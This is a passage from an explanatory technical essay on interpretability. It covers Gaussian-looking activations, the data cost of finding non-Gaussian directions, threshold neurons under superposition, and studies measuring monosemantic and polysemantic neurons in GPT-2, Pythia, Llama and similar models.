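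If the vectors have different lengths, most projections look like a mixture of wide and narrow bell curves with the same centre. Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, therefore searches for interesting directions by comparing each projection with a Gaussian mixture fitted to the data. This avoids mistaking tails caused only by differences in length for structure along a particular direction.

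So we should expect a bell curve along most directions in almost any high-dimensional data, including data with very clear structure. The worry holds only if the activations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that their projection onto every direction is Gaussian. The histograms of GPT-2's coordinates cover at most 1,024 directions per layer, out of infinitely many.

Even exactly Gaussian coordinates would not be enough. Let the first coordinate be a Gaussian variable $x$, and let the second be $x$ or $-x$, depending on the toss of a coin. Each coordinate is perfectly Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but all the points lie on two diagonal lines. Along either diagonal, the value is 0 half the time and the excess kurtosis is 3. A network with two features that are never active together could produce such data. (Cramér's theorem does not rule this out, because these features are not independent.)

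### The cost of searching

Checking a direction chosen in advance takes little data. The standard error of excess kurtosis for near-Gaussian data, $\sqrt{24/n}$, does not depend on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 tokens it is about 0.05, whereas the gap between a single-feature direction and a random one was 1.2 in the earlier table. Even with a million candidates, chance deviations would reach only about five standard errors, or 0.25.

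The search is much harder without candidate directions to test. A feature's contribution to excess kurtosis scales with the fourth power of the overlap between its direction and the one being tested. At 60 degrees the overlap is 0.5, so a feature that adds 1.2 along its own direction adds only about 0.08. A random direction in 768 dimensions comes within 60 degrees of a given feature's direction less than once in $10^{49}$ tries. Even with 16,384 features, the chance of coming that close to any of them is only about one in $10^{45}$.

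A better method starts from a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it to make the projection less Gaussian. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) worked out how much data this takes. Their artificial data are Gaussian in every direction except one, where they add a signal of $+1$ or $-1$ to the noise. They then rescale the data to have the same variance in every direction, which prevents PCA from finding the hidden one. The table gives the number of samples needed to find it. The first two rows come from earlier work they cite, and the last column ignores constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

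| Method | Samples needed grow as | With $d = 768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which takes exponential time | $d$ | 768 |
| Best algorithms that run in polynomial time | $d^2$ | 590,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, one new sample per step | $d^3$ | 450 million |
| FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm | $d^4$ | 350 billion |

A rough calculation supports the $d^4$ figure for FastICA. A random starting direction typically has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the hidden one. If the excess kurtosis along the hidden direction is $\kappa$, the excess kurtosis along the starting direction is $\kappa/d^2$. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ samples is this small only when $n$ is about $24d^4/\kappa^2$. Ricci and colleagues prove that with unlimited data a single step of FastICA would find the direction almost exactly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the noise of finite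 samples. In their experiments, FastICA made no progress with $d^2$ samples per step and succeeded within a few steps with $d^4$.

Ricci and colleagues show that gradient descent needs only about $d^2$ samples if it averages the objective over directions far from the current one and uses excess kurtosis to measure non-Gaussianity. They also cite a method by Auddy and Yuan that reduces FastICA's requirement to $d^2$ samples by choosing a better starting direction.

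Real data may be easier too. On small patches of photographs, FastICA failed to find a non-Gaussian direction with $2d$ samples but found one with $2d^2$. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. This is consistent with the rough formula, in which making $\kappa$ ten times larger reduces $n$ a hundredfold. But they could not measure the strength of the non-Gaussianity precisely, because their estimates varied with patch size. Their proof for FastICA also excludes signals with very heavy tails, although simulations with a Laplace-distributed signal needed about as much data as the theory predicts.

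Collecting $d^2$ samples is easy for language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used a million activations per layer of GPT-2 Small, about $1.7d^2$, and found directions much less Gaussian than random ones. Such directions could not exist if the activations were jointly Gaussian.

Some hidden directions are much harder to find than others. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) also studies data that are Gaussian in all but one direction, but there the first $m$ moments along that direction (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on up to $x^m$) match those of a Gaussian. Its hardness result covers statistical query algorithms, which have access to approximate averages over the data but not to individual examples. These algorithms include PCA, methods based on moments and many forms of local search.

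Such an algorithm must either make a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of $d$, or use averages so precise that they become impractical to obtain as $m$ increases. Every average of order $m$ or lower looks Gaussian in every direction, so the algorithm has to use the moments of order $m+1$, and there are roughly $d^{m+1}$ of those. It can't narrow the search by elimination either, because there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions and ruling out one gives almost no information about the others. The bound applies to running time rather than the amount of data, since a slow enough algorithm could succeed with far less data.

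For sparse features, this bound grows only as a fixed power of $d$. Rescaled to variance 1, a sparse feature with symmetric strengths matches a Gaussian in its first three moments, but its fourth is much larger, so $m$ is only 3. A feature whose strength is never negative already differs in the third moment. The bound would grow faster than any fixed power of $d$ only if features matched a Gaussian in more and more moments as $d$ grew, and being absent from most tokens prevents that.

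Both papers assume a single hidden direction against a perfectly Gaussian background. A language model has thousands of features, which offer many more targets but also make the background less regular, and neither paper works out the net effect. Finding sparse features seems to be difficult because it takes a lot of data and computing power, which a better algorithm can reduce. But if features are truly Gaussian, no algorithm can find their directions from the activations alone.

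### Labels, interventions and weights

Researchers usually have more than the activations. They know which text produced each vector, they can change the activations and run the rest of the network, and they have the weights.

Suppose half the tokens in a set are French and half are English. Along some direction, the French values are Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and the English values are Gaussian with a mean of $-0.5$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The combined histogram has a single peak and an excess kurtosis of $-0.08$. With 100 labelled tokens of each language, the difference between the two means is about seven times its standard error. It would take about 190,000 tokens to detect the departure from a Gaussian as reliably using kurtosis alone.

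Labels can also identify the direction of a feature whose strength is exactly Gaussian, even when the activations are distributed identically in every direction. Suppose $s_1$ measures how formal a passage is, and people have rated each passage for formality. If we multiply each activation vector by its rating and take the average, the contributions of features unrelated to formality tend to cancel, which leaves a vector along $\mathbf{d}_1$. With perfect ratings and 768 dimensions of equal variance, about 77,000 rated passages would give the direction to within about 6 degrees. If the ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with the feature, the same accuracy would take four times as many passages.

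This method can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. If formal passages also tend to be long, the estimated direction will partly reflect length. The network also may not use the information, even if a researcher can decode it.

Interventions test whether the network uses a direction. In the example of two Gaussian features, suppose the next layer responds only to $s_1$. Adding a small vector along $\mathbf{d}_1$ then changes the output, while adding one along $\mathbf{d}_2$ has no effect. A vector of the same length at an angle $\theta$ to $\mathbf{d}_1$ has $\cos\theta$ times the effect of the one along $\mathbf{d}_1$. We can therefore identify $\mathbf{d}_1$ from these effects, which we couldn't do from the activations alone. Engels and colleagues intervened in this way on features arranged in a circle, and their result did not depend on how often each position on the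 circle occurred. Large changes can be misleading, though, because they may push the network into states that never arise from real text.

Each neuron's input weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ specify the direction it reads, so the weights of GPT-2 Medium give us 98,304 directions without any search. Rotating a round cloud of activations doesn't change its distribution, but it does change the value $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}$ that each neuron receives for a given token if the weights stay fixed. If we rotate the weights too, the overlap between one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights stays the same, so we can still trace which neurons feed into which. Avrahamy and colleagues' vocabulary scores also come from the weights alone.

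A neuron whose weighted sum is perfectly Gaussian is as easy to locate as any other. A researcher can sort tokens by its activation, change that activation and watch the output, or trace its connections. But the direction defined by its weights may not have a single meaning. If the weights combine ten features equally, the tokens with the highest activations will reflect all ten.

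## How a neuron can pick one feature out of the mixture

If a neuron's input weights point along one feature's direction, its weighted sum still looks close to Gaussian over a whole text. The neuron's bias and nonlinear function can still turn that sum into a selective detector for the feature, as long as interference from other features is not too large.

### Setting a threshold

If the weights equal the direction $\mathbf{d}_1$, the weighted sum is

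$$v = s_1 + \sum_{i\ge 2} s_i\,(\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The first term is the strength of feature 1 and the rest is interference. Give the neuron a constant of $-t$ and a ReLU, and it outputs $v - t$ when $v$ is above $t$ and 0 otherwise. (GPT-2's GELU has a rounded corner where ReLU has a sharp one, but scaling up the weights and the constant together makes the corner sharper relative to the signal.)

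The earlier hypothetical model has 16,384 features, each present on 0.5% of tokens, in 768 dimensions. If a feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, the interference still has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{82/768}$, or 0.33. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same $\sqrt{k/d}$ scaling for $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions. The sum $v$ is therefore centred on 0 when the feature is absent and on 1 when it is present, with the same spread in both cases.

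Of a million tokens, 5,000 contain the feature and the other 995,000 do not. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron fires on a token without the feature if the interference exceeds 0.5, which is 1.53 standard deviations. This happens with probability 6.3%, giving 62,600 false alarms. The neuron misses the feature only if the interference is below $-0.5$, so it detects 94% of occurrences, or 4,685. The feature is therefore present on $4{,}685/(4{,}685+62{,}600)$, or 7%, of the tokens on which the neuron fires.

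| Dimensions | Threshold | Occurrences caught | False alarms per million tokens | Feature present when the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.5 | 94% | 62,600 | 7% |
| 768 | 1.0 | 50% | 1,090 | 70% |
| 768 | 1.2 | 27% | 120 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | almost 100% | 200 | 96% |

The feature is so rare that even a small error rate on the other tokens produces more false alarms than correct detections. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but also misses most of the feature's occurrences. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a threshold can exclude most false alarms without missing most occurrences.

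The neuron's output has a very different distribution from its input. In 768 dimensions, the weighted sum going into the neuron has an excess kurtosis of about 0.4. With a threshold of 1.0, the neuron outputs 0 on 99.6% of tokens, and its activation has an excess kurtosis of about 1,070. A very selective neuron can therefore have a bell-shaped histogram of inputs.

Near-Gaussian interference is also easier to filter out than heavy-tailed interference. If it had a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, a threshold of 1.0 would let through about 6,550 false alarms per million tokens, and the feature would be present on only 28% of the tokens on which the neuron fires. Mixing hides the feature from someone looking at the histogram, but it also makes large coincidences rare, which is what a threshold needs. (The interference in the example is not exactly Gaussian. Its slightly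 heavier tails would raise the 1,090 false alarms to about 1,200.)

### Why the strongest activations look clean

The table counts every token above the threshold equally, but the evidence for the feature grows quickly with $v$. Dividing the two bell curves and multiplying by the prior odds gives

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid v)}{P(\text{absent}\mid v)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{v-\tfrac12}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

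where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the interference. With $\sigma^2 = 0.107$, every increase of 0.1 in $v$ multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The probability that the feature is present is 0.5% at $v = 0.5$, 8% at 0.8, 35% at 1.0, 78% at 1.2 and 98% at 1.5.

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. In this model, about 99% of the roughly 300 highest values in a million tokens come from the feature, so the neuron would look monosemantic. But if its threshold is 0.5, about 95% of the tokens on which it fires have $v$ between 0.5 and 1.0, and only 3% of those tokens contain the feature.

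The false alarms in the middle range have no common theme in this example, because a typical overlap is only 0.036 and each false alarm therefore takes many unrelated features to produce. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, by contrast, many neurons had a large weight on one feature and smaller weights on one or more others. Suppose a neuron in the example gives a second feature half the weight of the first. A value of 0.75 is then equally likely to come from either feature, but a value of 1.5 is 17 times as likely to come from the first. The strongest activations still appear to represent a single feature, but the middle range includes a second feature that a researcher could recognise.

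Elhage and colleagues point out that this resembles reports on real language models, in which many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower ones. The top examples alone don't show whether a neuron has secondary features or only interference.

### When a feature gets its own neuron

Whether a feature has to share a dimension depends on how often it occurs and how important it is. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature's importance is the weight on its squared error in the training loss. Their simplest case has two features and one dimension, so the network can either ignore one feature or store both by pointing them in opposite directions.

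The costs are easy to work out. Let each feature be present with probability $p$, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the second feature have importance $I$ relative to the first. Ignoring the second feature costs its variance times its importance:

$$I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

If the network stores both, the single number is $x_1 - x_2$. One output keeps its positive part and the other keeps its negative part, so the network makes no error unless both features are present. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected cost is

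$$\frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}$$

The error from sharing has a factor of $p^2$ because sharing fails only when both features are present. Two equally important features should share if each is present less than 57% of the time. At $p = 0.1$, sharing is best unless one feature is more than 17.5 times as important as the other. At $p = 0.01$, that threshold rises to about 200 times. Elhage and colleagues compared such solutions with networks they had trained, and in both, the best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied.

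Similar transitions occurred in models with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the best solutions changed from monosemantic neurons to polysemantic ones as the features became sparser, and some networks contained both. Another experiment used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons.

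Some of the neurons in that experiment were shared unequally between two features. One might read feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of $-\tfrac12$, then write to their outputs with weights of $\tfrac12$ and 2. When B is $-1$, the neuron's activation is 0.5, so it correctly writes 1 to B's output and adds only 0.25 to A's. When A is 1, the activation is 2, so the neuron correctly writes 1 to A's output but wrongly writes 4 to B's. Another neuron pushes B's output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would miss both the error and its correction.

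Whether a neuron represents a single feature depends on training as well as on the features' sparsity and importance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a fixed random projection into 64 dimensions. About eight features were active at a time. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. Networks that started with strongly negative biases became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried.

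The monosemantic neurons had learned the thresholding described above. For a feature with one neuron, the output stayed at 0 until the feature's strength reached about 0.4. When Jermyn and colleagues made all the features four times rarer, interference decreased and the cutoff fell to about 0.3. A few features had two neurons, which let the response bend twice and follow strong signals more accurately.

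Even the most monosemantic networks still had about as many highly polysemantic neurons as input dimensions. Together, these neurons passed on a weak linear copy of the input, which slightly raised each output in proportion to the feature's strength.

In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, monosemantic neurons began to disappear when the average number of active features reached a quarter of the number of dimensions, and almost none were left at twice the number of dimensions. A ratio of 82 active features to 768 dimensions is well below a quarter. But those networks had twice as many neurons as features, whereas one layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. If that layer had to handle 16,384 features, at most 19% of them could have a dedicated neuron.

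### How much a layer can compute

Networks also have to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both French and legal. The obvious method gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Covering every pair of 16,384 features this way would take 134 million neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do it with far fewer neurons, none of which is dedicated to a single pair of features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To find out whether a text is both French and legal, a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets include both features. If both are present, all these neurons fire and the average is 1. If the text is French poetry, only those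 whose subsets also include poetry fire. If that is one in ten, the average is 0.1, which is easy to tell apart from 1.

Each such step leaves a small error, and the errors could grow exponentially over many layers. A threshold can remove them before they build up. For instance, $2.5\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.7)]$ turns any value below 0.3 into 0 and any value above 0.7 into 1. This takes two neurons per feature, but Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of width $d$ can reduce the errors on roughly $d^{1.5}$ features at once. A network that alternates such layers with layers that compute can imitate a deep logical circuit much wider than itself.

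These results describe how the required width grows, but they are a poor guide to networks of realistic size. The width needed for $m$ features, at most $s$ of them active, is about $m^{2/3}s^2$, leaving out logarithmic factors. With 16,384 features and 82 active, this is more than four million neurons. The proofs also assume that features are binary and sparse, and Hänni and colleagues say that some features of a real network may not meet these assumptions. They also mention weak evidence for error correction in GPT-2 Small, whose output hardly changes when researchers move an activation vector a small distance.

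They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND. A researcher could therefore decode "French and legal" from a layer even if it never learned the combination and later layers don't use it.

Li and colleagues ask instead how wide the residual stream must be if every decision has its own threshold neuron. Their model has $m$ binary features with random directions, exactly $k$ of which are active. Among the $m-k$ absent features, the largest false reading is about $\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}$ standard deviations above 0. Among the $k$ present ones, the weakest reading is about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations below 1. A single threshold can separate the two groups only if these deviations fit into the gap between 0 and 1. Since the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k/d}$, this requires

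$$d > k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

The square roots overstate the extremes in small cases, so Li and colleagues also give a version that uses exact Gaussian quantiles. With 82 of 16,384 features active, this version gives a width of about 3,000, which still leaves an average of one false alarm and one miss per token. The example's 768 dimensions are far too few, and with a threshold of 1.0, an average token would produce 18 false alarms and miss 41 of its 82 features. In 4,096 dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 produces 3.3 false alarms per token, and raising it to 0.61 leaves 0.12 false alarms and 0.25 misses.

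Computing every pairwise AND directly from the stream would take about 9,200 dimensions. The neurons would have to distinguish the sum of the two weakest present features from the sum of the strongest present feature and the strongest false reading.

The average number of errors can be misleading. One unusually strong false reading disrupts every AND that uses it, so errors occur in large clusters. In one simulation with an extremely large number of features, none of the 4,096 random draws had errors, even though the expected number per draw was $2.8\times10^{19}$.

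Better constructions than these may exist, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) establishes lower bounds that no network can beat when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Some limits disappear if features need not have directions. Li and colleagues note that a nonlinear code could support all the pairwise ANDs in a number of dimensions proportional to $k$, but it would need very large coefficients and leave very small margins for error.

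### Correlated features and learned directions

The main objection to these calculations is that real features are correlated and their directions are learned, not random. With 82 active features, overlaps of typical size and random sign add up to about 0.33. With the same sign, they would add up to 3, and the neuron would fire strongly even when its feature was absent. Li and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose which features are active, the interference grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$, and the required width in proportion to $k^2$. They leave correlated and learned directions as an open problem.

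Training could also make features interfere less than they would if their directions were random. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on bundles of features that occur together, the models gave the features within a bundle nearly perpendicular directions. Most of the overlap was between features from different bundles, which were seldom active at once. Features that never occurred together often pointed in opposite directions, so that an active feature pushed the other's reading below zero, where a ReLU removes it. When there were too few dimensions to keep correlated features perpendicular, the models placed them close together or merged them into one direction, which made them indistinguishable.

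A network cannot reduce interference much by spreading its directions out more evenly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite the Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the average squared overlap of a set of vectors. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00124, and random directions average 0.00130. If features were independent and equally common, the best arrangement would reduce the variance of the interference by only about 5%. Larger gains have to come from choosing which features overlap.

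Miller and colleagues tested whether reducing overlap helps in a real language model. They further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between them. They then inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems with those directions fixed. The directions overlapped most when there was no penalty, so they do not become orthogonal without one. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems was about the same at every penalty strength. Because the model had adapted to the inserted directions, the experiment provides little evidence about how cleanly its original neurons read their features.

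To test interference, Miller and colleagues swapped the direction for one first name with the direction for another while the model solved a problem. The correct new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. The effect on the rest of the answer was less clear. The strongest penalty scored slightly higher than no penalty on a measure of how much of the original wording survived the swap (0.773 against 0.763), but the two weaker penalties scored lower (0.746 and 0.730).

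## What individual neurons turn out to respond to

A threshold can make a neuron selective, but finding out how many neurons are selective requires measurements on trained models. Researchers have found neurons that respond almost exclusively to French text or to JavaScript, and others that respond to a long list of unrelated phrases. How common each kind appears depends partly on the measure used.

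### Measures of monosemanticity

In a toy model, the researcher knows every feature in advance. Jermyn and colleagues could therefore turn on each feature by itself at strength 1 and record the neuron's activation $h_j$ for feature $j$. Their measure is the strongest response divided by the sum of all the positive ones:

$$r = \frac{\max_j h_j}{\sum_j \max(0, h_j)}$$

A neuron that responds to one feature has a score of $r = 1$, and a neuron that responds equally to $k$ features has $r = 1/k$. Neurons counted as monosemantic if $r$ was above 0.999. Most of the polysemantic neurons in the networks responded to most of the 512 features, which left few that would count as low-degree, or responding to only a few features.

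The ratio can miss false alarms because it tests features one at a time. In the earlier example of a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 in 768 dimensions, no other feature can push the neuron over the threshold alone, so its ratio is exactly 1. Yet the neuron's feature is present on only 7% of the tokens on which the neuron fires, because several weak overlaps can add up. The ratio also requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a language model.

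*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) instead divides the inputs into clusters and calculates the share of a neuron's total activation energy that comes from one cluster. Among neurons whose weights align with a cluster, it counts those with a share above one half as monosemantic. A neuron with 60% from one cluster and 40% from another would pass this test and fail the 0.999 test, so two papers can report very different numbers of monosemantic neurons even if they agree about how each neuron responds.

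*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse probing to language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a labelled feature, such as French text, is present. A sparse probe can use only a few neurons, and a one-neuron probe tests whether a single neuron is enough. The paper scored probes with F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the probe predicts it) with recall (how many of the feature's occurrences the probe catches) and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

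A neuron with a high F1 for one concept can still respond to others. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. To see how, suppose titles make up 0.1% of all tokens and headings 0.2%. A test set of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others would contain about two heading tokens, so a neuron that fires on all title and heading tokens would have an F1 of 0.999. In the full text, two thirds of its activations would be on headings.

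A feature can need several neurons without being in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent living female football players by combining these with a football neuron. A probe for this feature would then do badly with one neuron and well with all three, even if each neuron were monosemantic.

Other researchers score written descriptions of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI had a language model describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and a common way to grade such descriptions is to have another model use them to predict the neuron's activations. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) question how reliably one language model can predict another's activations. They instead generate ten texts about the described concept, compare each with 1,000 ordinary texts, and calculate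 how often the neuron responds more strongly to the generated text. This score, the AUC, is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect separation. It doesn't test whether the description is complete, so a description of one concept could score 1 even if the neuron responds to five.

### Dedicated neurons and shared neurons

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features ranged from parts of speech and programming languages to facts about people.

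Researchers expected features that describe a whole passage to have their own neurons, because such features seem important enough to protect from interference. They did find neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that fired almost only in French text, Go code or US patents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron responded to it only in Go.

To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron increased the loss on French text by only 0.2%, presumably because other neurons carry similar information.

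Most models receive "social security" as two tokens and have to combine them to represent a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect any of 21 such compounds and found many in the early layers that distinguished a compound almost perfectly from its separate words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

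Three of these neurons together could still detect "social security". Suppose each activates at 1 on that phrase and at up to 1.5 on its own set of other phrases, and the sets don't overlap. Their activations then sum to 3 on "social security" and to at most 1.5 on anything else. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so the features never occur together. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed, although each neuron alone responded more strongly to some other inputs. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers shares neurons among features in this way much more than the remaining layers do.

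On average, larger models represented each feature with fewer neurons. Some facts and contexts had a single neuron only in the larger models, whereas the representation of parts of speech and compounds changed little with size. A larger model might also replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons, even though each neuron was more specific.

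### Neurons that recur across models

Gurnee and a different group of colleagues then looked for neurons without choosing concepts first. They reasoned that a neuron that reappears when the same model is retrained is more likely to have a clear meaning. For *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they ran five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the correlations. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which is the correlation to expect if individual neurons were no different from random mixtures of neurons.

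A neuron counted as universal if the difference was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold. The proportion was similar in a small Pythia model and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%. Most of these neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded to medical text, and one fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma.

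The study also provides the single-neuron statistics that the 2023 histograms lacked. It measured the distribution of each neuron's weighted sum, before the nonlinearity, over all 100 million tokens. The sums of universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis. They were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect of neurons that respond only to a specific feature. These neurons also had large weights and strongly negative constants, so they activated less often. The sums of other neurons usually had a skew and excess kurtosis of about 0, like a Gaussian.

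I think this is the best evidence for the worry. A typical GPT-2 neuron's weighted sum is close to Gaussian even when measured on its own, so pooling cannot explain the result. The neurons that are easiest to interpret are the ones whose weighted sums are not close to Gaussian.

However, an excess kurtosis of "about 0" is weak evidence about the number of concepts. In the hypothetical model with 768 dimensions, a direction with five features had an excess kurtosis of 0.34 and a random direction 0.11, and a summary could describe either as roughly Gaussian. The method may also favour neurons with heavy tails. Two neurons that fire strongly on the same few tokens will be highly correlated almost regardless of their activations on other tokens, while two neurons with Gaussian sums have to agree over the whole text.

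The share of monosemantic neurons could be higher than 1–5%. If one copy of GPT-2 has a dedicated neuron for a feature and the other copies spread that feature over three neurons, the dedicated neuron has no match in them and fails the test.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to different model families with up to 30 billion parameters. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by their activations on about 10 million tokens. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million would multiply the matches by roughly 7 to 15 but reduce their share of all neurons to between 14% and 31% of what it was. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

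To explain the trend, they suppose that a network has a limited capacity for giving features clean neurons. Let $s_r$ be the variance that the $r$-th most important feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from all other features there. With $N$ neurons, the network chooses these values to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le cN$$

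where $\beta > 1$ controls how quickly importance declines and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean neuron brings less and less benefit. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features more important than rank $r_0$, and 0 for the others. The cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so a larger network gives more features a clean neuron and also makes the existing ones cleaner. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Since $\beta$ is a free parameter, the fit alone is only modest support.

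In this model, neurons match across networks only if $s_r$ is above 1, which means that one feature supplies more than half of the neuron's variance. The neuron's input then keeps more than a quarter of that feature's excess kurtosis, by the rule of shares. This would explain why recurring neurons are non-Gaussian, and it doesn't require the other neurons to be meaningless.

Dravid and colleagues also tested the prediction that shared neurons respond more selectively in larger models. They measured the kurtosis of each neuron's effects on the vocabulary, the same kind of score that separated single-concept neurons from random ones in Llama-2-7B. In Pythia, this kurtosis rose with model size for the shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The measure is indirect, because a neuron could respond only to French and still slightly affect the scores of thousands of words, which would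 give it low vocabulary kurtosis.

Dravid and colleagues used only the activations of one matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, and achieved an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. GPT-2 XL learned JavaScript almost as well from the functions the matched neuron selected as from correctly labelled ones. But the collection contained only code, so the experiment did not test whether the neuron also responds to something in ordinary prose.

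### How many concepts a neuron has

Kopf and colleagues designed their method, PRISM, to describe neurons that respond to several concepts. For each neuron, it takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes what the texts that most activate the neuron in each cluster have in common. Kopf and colleagues judge how polysemantic the neuron is by how similar the five descriptions are to one another.

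OpenAI had listed one neuron in a late layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, time periods and indefinite articles. Seven participants rated how varied the descriptions were for eight units, and their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's.

PRISM cannot count a neuron's concepts because the number of clusters is fixed in advance. Changing that number for 60 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL gave these AUC scores:

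| Descriptions per neuron | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64 on the same neurons. About half of PRISM's advantage with five descriptions therefore came from writing a better single description. Some of the rest is luck. With only ten test texts per description, the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.6 on average. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best description scored 0.71 and the average one 0.52, which is close to chance.

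*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts per neuron vary. One language model lists everything that a neuron's most activating texts might have in common, and another splits the list into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm then merges the conditions that mean the same thing. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 concepts in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

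These are direct estimates of $k$, and they are low. In Gemma and Qwen, a person could check every possible reading of a chain of three neurons. However, one cannot tell from an average of 2.3 how many neurons have just one concept. The counts also depend on how finely the language model divides its list and how readily the algorithm merges items. Even after Liu and colleagues refined the descriptions, predicted and actual activations in Llama had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so the descriptions accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation.

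Avrahamy and colleagues decomposed neurons using only their weights. Their method, ROTATE, repeatedly turns a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions with high vocabulary kurtosis. After each turn, it excludes the words responsible for the high kurtosis so that the next turn finds a different direction. They ran it 50 times on each weight vector, so the number of directions it produces depends on that choice and doesn't measure how many concepts there are.

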